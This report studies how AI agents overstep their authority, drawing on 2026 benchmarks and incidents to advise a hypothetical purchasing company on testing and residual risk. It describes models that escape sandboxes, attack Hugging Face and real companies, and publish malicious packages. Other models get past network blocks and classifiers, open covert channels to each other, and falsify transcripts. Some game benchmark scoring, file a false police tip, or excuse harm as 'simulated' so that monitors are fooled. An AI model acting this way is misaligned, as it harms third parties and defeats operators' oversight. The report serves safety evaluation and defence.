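Agents in AuthorizationBench consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs where agents consulted the user.

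Asking may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents chose when to ask. An obvious limit may prompt an agent to ask and also be easy to respect without an answer. The adjustment accounts for broad areas such as finance and travel but not for differences between individual tasks. A fair test would determine at random when agents consult the user, for example by giving them a way to do so in only half the runs of each task.

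The order of events is another problem, because asking can't prevent an overstep that has already happened. Of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked and overstepped, 214 (68.4%) contain no question until after the first overstep. Counting those 214 as runs without a question would cut the overstep rate among the remaining runs with one to about 5%. But this would make asking look too effective, because an agent that oversteps at its third step has only two earlier steps in which to ask, while one that never oversteps has the whole run.

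Better evidence that asking helps comes from OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, which it ran with and without an instruction that it gives its deployed agents. This confirmation policy lists occasions when the model must stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

| Model | Unintended outcomes, no policy | Unintended outcomes, with policy | Unauthorized transactions, no policy | Unauthorized transactions, with policy |
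|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For the three older models, the policy cut unintended outcomes by more than half and unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Since OpenAI decided which runs had the policy, the agents' own choices about when to ask can't explain the improvement. But the policy specifies when to ask, so its success doesn't show that a model would recognize those occasions without it. The improvement also suggests that the models had not already been asking whenever they should.

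In 1,002 of the 1,315 AuthorizationBench runs where agents overstepped their authority, they never consulted the user. The benchmark can't show whether they were unsure and continued anyway or didn't notice the limit. Either way, the company can't rely on agents' questions to warn it of an overstep.

Agents sometimes ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for instance by submitting malicious code under a false identity. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra often tried to ask permission for certain actions (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Astra also often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might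 behave differently with real targets.

Stating the limit had a large effect here, as it did in the coding tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the exercise didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the exercise ruled it out more explicitly.

The simulated user in AuthorizationBench also refused every overstep that agents proposed. Real people are more lenient, as Yan's participants were, so being asked may protect them less than it did in the benchmark. The purchasing company would still gain more from telling the assistant when to ask than from relying on it to ask without instructions.

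### Long tasks

Both benchmarks use short tasks. AuthorizationBench stopped each run after five minutes or 35 turns, and in one harness Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the turn limit 43% of the time. Cao and colleagues designed tasks that an agent could finish in two to five tool calls. OpenAI's simulation of coding work starts from real conversations but tests only one further turn. None of these tests shows how an agent behaves over days or weeks, the timescale that matters for the purchasing assistant.

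Even in short runs, agents overstep their authority in different ways at different stages. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, when agents read data they didn't need, they mostly did so between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Expanding the task, or leaving something running afterwards, tended to happen between 60% and 80% of the way through.

This pattern may come from the tasks rather than from a change in the agent. A hint appears only after a particular step, and an agent has little reason to schedule a follow-up until the main work is done. To separate the two explanations, a company could simulate a month of purchasing and offer the assistant the same forbidden shortcut at random points. If it took the shortcut more often in the fourth week than in the first, time or accumulated context would be the likely cause.

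It is tempting to work out the risk of a long job from the short tests. If a job contained ten situations like those in AuthorizationBench, and an agent overstepped in each with an independent chance of 19.2%, the chance of at least one overstep would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88.

But repeated runs of one task are far from independent. The researchers ran 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness. A single run finished safely 75.7% of the time. If every run had independently had that chance of finishing safely, all three runs would have been safe in about 43% of the sets, but they were safe in 63.6%. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the three models that drifted most. When one of these models drifted on a task at all, it drifted in 83–86% of its attempts at that task on average.

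An agent therefore tends to fail repeatedly in the same situations and to handle others well. A month of nearly identical orders could be much safer than calculated, while a month in which new situations keep arising could come closer to the calculated risk. An agent that gradually lost track of its limits could do even worse. Because failures cluster, the purchasing company also has reason to treat a single overstep as a continuing weakness. If the assistant once pays a supplier in advance to get a discount, it will probably do so the next time a supplier offers one, unless the company adds a rule against prepayment and has an enforcement point apply it.

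## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even a careful test of the purchasing assistant is useful only if the assistant behaves the same way in real use. This requires four further assumptions. The agent has to act the same whether or not it takes its surroundings for a test or a simulation. It has to accept a refusal instead of looking for a way around it. Agents that the company runs separately have to stay separate. Finally, someone has to notice an overstep soon after it happens. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide evidence on all four assumptions, and most of it is discouraging.

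### The boundaries that failed

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack into software. It told each agent to attack a target program through one specified weakness. The agents could install software from an internal server, but OpenAI intended to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through the server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and most aimed to learn how the benchmark scored them so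 that they could cheat.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents from hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

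Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less severe actions on live websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent Philadelphia police a made-up witness account.

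| Incident | Boundary the operator intended | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No open internet, no contact between agents, one permitted weakness per task | Agents crossed all three, but the shared server did nothing to keep them apart |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | No internet access | Misconfigured, and the prompts didn't say which systems were in scope |
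| Restricted data on live websites | Tokens, fees and limits in a tool for fetching pages | Models crossed them |
| False police tip | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions | Missing for ordinary forms |

The last row relies on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's admission that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions." The rule against destructive submissions arguably covers a false murder tip, but the model had to infer that.

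Anthropic believes the four hacking incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. A purchasing assistant can't be isolated in that way because it has to reach suppliers. Isolation also wouldn't have helped in a test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

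The investigators could establish what the agents did more firmly than why they did it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. But agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and METR couldn't rule out undetected falsification. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents involved, to read most of the material.

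*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. In its October report, Anthropic withheld details to protect the websites involved, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement that the harm was minimal.

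### Taking the real world for a simulation

In these incidents, models were in contact with the real world and behaved worse while describing it as a test. The usual concern is the opposite, that an agent will recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use.

Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

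The model might have gone ahead even if it had accepted the evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic reran it from a point just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned that plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

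Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Anthropic reran that case too, adding one piece of information at a time.

| What Anthropic added | Only read data on the real site | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 17% |
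| A notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

For this model, evidence about authorization mattered much more than evidence about reality. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the permission did not. A harness could ask an agent the same question before each consequential action and compare the answer with the permission actually granted. Nobody has tested whether agents would keep answering honestly once the question became routine.

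Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. The results therefore do not show whether these models would stop in a real system or wrongly conclude that it was fake too and take the harmful action.

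Training may encourage models to mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so models may lean toward that explanation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In one of these episodes, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card.

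The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the specific web-research benchmark it was taking, then decrypted the answer key. This is good evidence that recognizing a test can change an agent's behavior, but it has little direct bearing on authorization because the task was to find information, not to act within a principal's limits. Anthropic's reruns are more relevant because they varied the information a model had about its authority, though each set started from a single transcript.

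An assistant that suspects its suppliers are fake might be unusually careful because someone is watching, or careless because no real money is at stake. The purchasing company therefore can't correct for this by assuming that the assistant will behave somewhat worse in real use.

### After a refusal

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but according to OpenAI, the agent then got past them. The models in Anthropic's October report similarly got around restrictions involving fees, tokens and tool limits. In each case the block came from software, and an agent that has learned to persist may treat such a block like any other technical problem.

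Anthropic calculated that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. The models also responded differently in a limited number of reruns. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the research model rarely continued its attack.

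A limit stated by the user had more effect on Mythos 5, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. If the purchasing assistant behaves similarly, a limit in the manager's first message could have lost much of its effect by the hundredth order. Repeating the limit just before each payment would take little effort, although the evidence for doing so comes from one model in an extreme situation.

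Clear instructions did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. They had one permitted way to solve each task, and many acknowledged that the attack was outside it. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that one agent refused to take part and a few limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour.

Two of Anthropic's cases suggest that agents also need an acceptable way to fail. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. The model tried seven more times during the run. In reruns of the research model's case, Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used it in every rerun, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The purchasing assistant should likewise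 be able to report that it cannot fill an order within its limits, and the company should count that as a correct result.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In May, OpenAI's agents had a shared credential for installing software, and OpenAI reports that they began communicating by using it to leave one another notes on the server. They did not need to break into anything, because permission to install software also let them communicate, which nobody had intended.

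Closing one channel did not keep the agents isolated from each other. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make to the server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave notes on it.

METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents with at least four hours on the message board before the attack took part in it. The agents copied one another's discoveries and took on one another's assignments, so the attack is closer to one failure that spread than to 700 independent failures.

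The agents also began to treat one another as a source of permission. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed the idea. At least 19 agents posted cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, but one agent acted on a signed authorization without checking the signature. No person had authorized any of the agents to approve an attack, and even a valid signature would have proved only which agent had sent the message.

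Agents almost never considered telling a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six that did, and none that tried to tell anyone.

Other evidence suggests that this kind of coordination is not inevitable. In each of the runs Anthropic assessed, the model worked alone. Anthropic also built a simulation of the Hugging Face attack that included notes from other agents. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs. Training therefore probably matters a great deal. However, the simulation was much simpler than the original attack, in which some agents worked for days alongside hundreds of others.

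A company can look for such channels before its agents find them. For each pair of agents, it can list every place where one can write and the other can read, including supplier notes, shared mailboxes and file names. It can then plant a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's material and check whether the phrase appears in the other's.

### How long the oversteps went unnoticed

| Overstep | When it happened | When the operator noticed | Delay |
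|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents start leaving notes | 12 May | About 26 May | Two weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | About seven months |

Outsiders sometimes reacted sooner than the AI companies did. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to a software repository, which removed it within an hour. But a company can't count on its suppliers to do the same. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification of the false tip went to a spam folder, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found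 it in its own logs. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

Detecting an overstep also does little good if nobody stops it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents that were using a server as a message board during an ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

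An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier. Anthropic later built monitors that halt a run when a model probes its boundaries, and they reliably caught these incidents in tests. But Anthropic designed them after the incidents, so it is less certain how well they would catch unfamiliar oversteps.

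Slow detection matters for the purchasing assistant because unauthorized actions accumulate. At ten a month, a company that took 72 days to notice the problem would have about 24 to investigate and, where possible, reverse.

### What incidents cannot establish

The incidents above are enough to reject the idea that agents always accept refusals or that operators always notice oversteps quickly. They can't show how often either assumption fails. Suppose agents have *N* opportunities to overstep, take each with probability *r*, and someone finds and reports a share *d* of the oversteps. The expected number of reported incidents is

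*K* = *N* · *r* · *d*.

A developer may have many reported incidents because its agents are less reliable, because it runs more of them, or because it searches its records more thoroughly.

Two searches by Anthropic show how much the measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The first covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. It found three incidents made up of six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same six runs and one more, or about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. A customer needs to know how often a model oversteps when it has both the means and a reason to do so, and neither rate measures that.

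The OpenAI figures have a similar problem. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the message board, but over 90% of those already active on it joined the attack. The lower figure should therefore not reassure a company whose agents share a channel.

Developers also choose what to search for and what to disclose. Anthropic announced its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and without that disclosure the incidents might have stayed unknown for longer. METR's investigation covered only the questions and dates it had agreed with OpenAI, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. METR also could not question the main model involved.

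The settings were unusual, too. In the hacking incidents, the developers had switched off safeguards that customers normally have and instructed the models to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, but its tests before release had not predicted these incidents either. The false police tip is closer to a purchasing assistant's work, since a commercially available model was filling in a web form, but it happened during a test. None of these cases came from a customer's deployment, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents overstep.

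### Comparing tests with real work

The most direct way to find out whether test results carry over is to give an agent the same work in simulation and in real use. The purchasing company could recreate a random sample of real requests in a simulation, with the same model version, tools and grant. In both settings, an enforcement point would record each attempted overstep and stop it before it took effect, which would make the live half of the study safe. Reviewers who don't know which setting a record came from would label the attempts. The company could also randomly vary whether the simulation looks realistic and whether it includes a reminder of the agent's limits.

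A study comparing how often agents overstep their authorization in tests and in real use would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an overstep rate of 1% from one of 2%, it would need about 2,300 independent opportunities to overstep in each setting. Because an agent's failures cluster, it would actually need more. The study would also miss any action that bypasses the enforcement point.

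The company would need a separate experiment to test how the assistant responds to refusals. It could block permitted actions at random and record whether, over the next twenty steps, the assistant stops, asks, finds another permitted method or tries to get around the block. Half the refusals could be plain error messages, and the other half could name the person who set the limit and give the reason. If the second kind works better, the company can improve safety by rewriting its error messages.

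No single company can supply the missing denominator for the whole industry, so regulators would have to require developers and large customers to report it. A useful report would give the number of runs, the hours worked, the tools and safeguards in place, and how many runs made each kind of overstep possible. It would also say when each overstep happened, when someone noticed it, when it stopped and when the affected people heard about it. The Decoder describes a proposal by METR that independent researchers also investigate, in serious cases, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fix would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

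Mandatory reporting could backfire by rewarding companies that don't look for incidents. METR faced a mild version of this problem, because it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Reports should therefore also include a measured success rate for the developer's search. To measure it, a developer would have someone plant known oversteps among its transcripts, then run its usual search and count how many it finds. That would give an estimate of *d*, at least for oversteps like the planted ones. A company that found no incidents because its search was poor would have to report the low success rate too.

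## Estimating the risk that remains after controls

Even a company that found every overstep in its records would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the controls are in place. In its simplest form,

residual risk = frequency × impact × share the controls fail to stop,

where frequency is how often the purchasing assistant attempts an unauthorized action and impact is the average loss when an attempt succeeds. With ten attempts a month, an average loss of $2,000 and controls that stop four attempts in five, the company should expect to lose 10 × $2,000 × 0.2 = $4,000 a month.

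The average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Two $2,000 mistakes a month and one $480,000 mistake every ten years both average $4,000 a month, but the $480,000 mistake could close a small company. The $2,000 figure is also a guess, and most companies would have little better to base an estimate on.

### Incidents before and after a control

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, writes residual risk as

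residual risk = (1 − *k*) × initial risk,

where *k* is the effectiveness of the controls, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Dixon suggests estimating it from the number of incidents before and after a control:

*k* = 1 − *N*(after) / *N*(before).

In Dixon's hypothetical example, a human approval process cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20. This gives *k* = 0.8, so a fifth of the original risk remains.

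Recorded incidents also vary with the agent's workload and with detection, so the same fall from 100 to 20 could mean very different things.

| What else changed between the two years | True fall in the rate of unauthorized actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| The agent did half as much work | 60% |
| The agent did twice as much work | 90% |
| The share of oversteps noticed fell from 80% to 40% | 60% |
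| The share noticed rose from 40% to 80% | 90% |
| The agent did half as much work and the share noticed also halved | 20% |

Detection could easily fall after a company adds an approval step, because staff who know that a manager approved each order may stop checking the invoices.

Chance also affects the estimate. If incidents occur independently, counts of 100 and 20 are compatible with any *k* from about 0.68 to 0.88. Companies also tend to add controls after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have had fewer incidents even without them.

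A control can also stop the cheap incidents and miss the expensive ones. Suppose the 80 incidents it prevented would have cost $100 each and the 20 that remain cost $10,000 each. The control then reduced the number of incidents by 80% but the total loss by less than 4%.

The company could avoid most of these problems by sending a random half of its requests through the new control for a few months, keeping its existing controls on both halves, and searching both equally hard for oversteps. It should then compare the losses from oversteps as well as the number of them.

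Dixon also proposes combining several kinds of risk, such as privacy and security, by weighting each according to its past losses. This gives zero weight to any kind of risk that has not yet caused a loss, however severe that loss could be. An agent with a short history will have many risks of this kind.

### How little a clean test proves

A company that is about to deploy an agent has no incidents to count, so it has to rely on tests. Suppose the purchasing assistant completes 300 independent trials, each a single action drawn at random from its real work, without a violation. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

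(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The bound for 300 trials is about 1%, so at 10,000 actions a month, the test cannot rule out about 100 unauthorized ones. To support a claim of fewer than one a month, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a violation, equal to three months of the assistant's actions. If one trial produced a violation, the company would need about 47,000 trials in total.

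An assistant that exceeds its authorization once in a thousand actions would pass the 300-trial test about 74% of the time, then average ten unauthorized actions a month.

Running 300 test tasks 100 times each would reach 30,000 runs, but most would add little because agents' failures cluster on particular tasks. If a vulnerable task fails 85% of the time, about the rate for the models that drifted most in the Authorization Drift Benchmark, two runs expose the weakness about 98% of the time. The number of different situations limits the test, and with 300 of them the company still can't exclude a weakness in about 1% of its work.

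A company with a fixed testing budget should usually test new situations before repeating tests, although repetition helps with tasks that an agent fails only occasionally.

Benchmark rates don't directly measure the company's risk. The 19.2% rate in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* comes from tasks that all contain some pressure to overstep, so the company first needs to know how often its own work creates such pressure. If one action in a hundred involved such pressure, and the assistant overstepped at the benchmark's rate, it would take about 19 unauthorized actions a month. The company could estimate how often the pressure actually occurs by having staff review a random sample of past requests.

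### Two checks that miss the same actions

Companies often respond to an imperfect control by adding another, but how much this reduces risk depends largely on whether the two miss the same actions. In Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, the classifier missed 11% and the human testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, about 9.5% of the commands (0.11 × 0.864) would get past both.

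The two rates alone do not establish this. If one check misses a share *a* and the other a share *b*, the share that both miss lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

Here that means anywhere from 0%, if people would have caught everything the classifier missed, to 11%, if they would have caught none of it.

The classifier and the testers saw the same 1,053 commands, and 110 of them (10.4%) got past both. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

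Assuming independence causes little error here because the testers caught so little, but it can cause much more when the controls are good. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 0.1% if they were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this problem by first measuring the effect of controls as a factor *K*, the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. A *K* of 5 corresponds to Dixon's *k* = 0.8. If controls act on separate steps of a failure, multiplying their factors gives an approximate combined factor. Overlapping controls have to be modelled together, or the calculation counts the same protection twice. If every missed command were a catastrophe, multiplying the factors from Anthropic's two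 rates would give a combined factor of 10.5, while accounting for the actual overlap gives 9.6.

Controls overlap most when they depend on the same information. The purchasing company might have a spending check, a classifier and a manager that all rely on the same supplier list. An attacker who gets a false account onto that list defeats all three. Phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract would add more protection than checking the list a fourth time.

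To measure the overlap, the company should test every control on the same planted actions and record each control's decision, even when another control has already refused the action. Ordinary logs rarely contain these later decisions, because an action blocked at the first check never reaches the second.

### Five methods and what they measure

Researchers have begun to quantify agent risk, but they define it differently. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) measures how active an agent is. The system first extracts any limits stated in the user's request, such as a recipient or a maximum payment. It then counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens used (the units of text a model processes). The threshold for each count is the 95th percentile of past runs on similar tasks.

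Software blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool not listed for that kind of task. When a count passes its threshold, the software holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by 50%. The agent may propose the same call again.

On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 simulated domains, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On three other benchmarks, including AgentDojo, it cut the rate to 1.4% or less. When there were no attacks, it lowered the task completion rate by at most five percentage points.

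Stated limits accounted for much of the reduction in successful attacks in DTap's telecom tasks, lowering the rate from 42.3% to 14.7%. The list of allowed tools lowered it to 6.4%. Adding the activity thresholds did not reduce it further, but on a benchmark called AgentDyn, adding them lowered the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%.

Unusual activity can signal trouble, but it doesn't measure harm. Sending $50,000 to the wrong account takes one call, while comparing 40 harmless quotes may take dozens. The thresholds are also based on past runs, so if the assistant has always read contracts it didn't need, RATION will treat that as normal.

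Two of the results also show why *k* is hard to estimate. In a test where a web page was missing, agents without protection acted unsafely in 10 of 12 runs, and agents with RATION did so in none. By the rule above, 12 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. A control's effectiveness can also change once attackers learn about it. When Du and colleagues let attackers adapt to the defence, the attack success rate in telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successful attacks altered the descriptions of tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy, and restoring the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%.

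In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) tries to price each action. Software makes a cautious estimate of how much more an action could cost than a safe substitute, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. It charges that amount against a fixed budget and runs the action only if enough remains. The paper's "authority frontier" is a curve showing what share of the agent's proposed authority the software releases at each budget.

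In a simulation of customer refunds, an unrestricted agent lost $302 on average. With a budget of 400 units, the software released 63% of the authority and average losses fell to $52. At 700 units it released 77% and losses were $147. At 1,000 units or more it released all of the authority, and losses returned to $302. These losses include the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, so blocking everything doesn't automatically score best. A manager could use results like these to choose how much autonomy to allow.

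A small change in the budget can also have a large effect. In Chen's database tests, raising the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 units increased the share of runs that carried out a destructive action from 0% to 53% and the average loss from $227 to $947.

The prices are the weak point. Chen wrote the loss rules for the simulation and used stand-ins for loss when replaying recorded retail and airline tasks. Chen proves that total losses stay within total charges with a chosen probability if each charge covers its action's loss with a stricter probability. If the company wanted 95% confidence over a month of 10,000 priced actions, and divided the permitted error equally, each charge could have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being too low. By the rule of three (3/*n*), confirming that would take about 600,000 actions with no charge too low, or five years of the assistant's work. Chen has not yet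 checked whether the charges meet the proof's condition on data held back from the calibration.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, set rules for combining restrictions from users, agents, tools and budgets. They report that their software intervened on 94.8% of events that violated a policy and that agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. Using 0.948 as *k* could overstate how many violations the controls stop, because an intervention can be a request for approval, which a person may grant. If half the interventions were approval requests, and the reviewers were as lenient as Anthropic's testers, the controls would stop only about 54% of violations. Tripathi and colleagues also acknowledge that having a control for every listed threat doesn't prove security, and that the rules depend on correct labels for tools and data.

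Karim and colleagues score a whole chain of events leading to a failure. Their formula is

risk = (*F* × *R* × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*,

where *F* is how often the threat arises, *R* how easily it reaches the system, *E* how easily it can be exploited, *S* the severity of the final outcome, and *A* how far the damage spreads. They calculate *K* by simulating how a system moves between states such as compromised, detected and recovered.

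Karim and colleagues score a warehouse robot at 2,563,283 and a banking agent at 966,412. They say the scores are useful only for comparison and are not calibrated to money or physical damage. Experts assigned most of the inputs. Even the comparison assumes that the five factors in the numerator are independent, which is doubtful, since a system that is easy to reach may also attract more attempts. The method could still help a company decide whether better detection or faster recovery would lower the score more, provided the answer stays the same under reasonable changes in the inputs.

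Dixon's own measure of initial risk, Belief-at-Risk, is the furthest from authorization. A language model estimates the probability that the stock market is in each of four states, from calm to crisis. The measure is then

uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Dixon tested the formula on daily prices of five large US companies and one index fund, so the results contain no unauthorized actions by an agent. The formula also gives a risk of zero whenever the model is completely certain, even if the model is wrong. For example, an assistant that is completely certain it may pay a new supplier in advance would score as safe even if it had no such permission. Dixon acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a confident but mistaken agent can be dangerous.

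| Method | What is measured | What is assumed | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATION (Du and colleagues) | Calls, changes and tokens; attacks that succeed in benchmarks | Past runs show acceptable behaviour; unusual activity signals risk | Whether activity is abnormal |
| Authority Frontier (Chen) | Actions released at each budget | Loss rules, prices and their calibration | Autonomy available for a given reserve |
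| Policy algebra (Tripathi and colleagues) | Interventions and completed tasks on a test workload | Correct labels; test events resemble real ones | How often the rules take effect |
| Failure-path scoring (Karim and colleagues) | Outcomes of a simulation | Event rates, severity and most other inputs | Which path scores higher |
| Belief-at-Risk (Dixon) | Share prices; a model's stated beliefs | The possible market states; that uncertainty tracks risk | Uncertainty weighted by market loss |

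None of the five methods has been checked against companies' actual losses from agents' unauthorized actions. For now, the purchasing company would probably learn more from the simple formula with a low and a high value for each input. Suppose it believes that the assistant attempts between 2 and 100 unauthorized actions a month, that each would cost $500 to $5,000 on average, and that the controls miss 10–50% of them. The expected loss is then between $100 and $250,000 a month. That range is too wide to approve a budget with, but the inputs show that frequency is the first thing to measure, because it is uncertain by a factor of 50, compared with 10 for impact and 5 for the miss rate.

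### What the assistant could still do

The company can rely less on such estimates if it also knows which unauthorized effects remain possible. For example, two assistants might each have placed 1,000 orders without a violation, but one can pay any bank account, while the other can pay only accounts on the supplier list. Their records are identical, but a single bad decision by the first could cost the company far more.

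Zhou and Zhang therefore propose measuring both behaviour and the unauthorized effects that remain enabled. For behaviour, a test would count blocked unauthorized attempts, actual violations, and permitted plans that the controls wrongly refused. For enabled effects, it would look for unused permissions and for unauthorized actions that the controls would allow if an agent attempted them.

A successful run under normal conditions is weak evidence about what an agent's access allows it to do, because the run may never use the excess access or encounter a timeout. Zhou and Zhang propose changing conditions during a test, for example by withdrawing a grant while two agents are retrying the same purchase. They also propose checking whether any restrictions are lost when software turns a policy into a credential.

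Wei and Xiong define two of their measures precisely enough to calculate. Let *C* be the set of effects the grant allows, *U* the set the agent used, and *M* the smallest set that would have been enough for the task. Then

share of the grant used = |*U* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|, and

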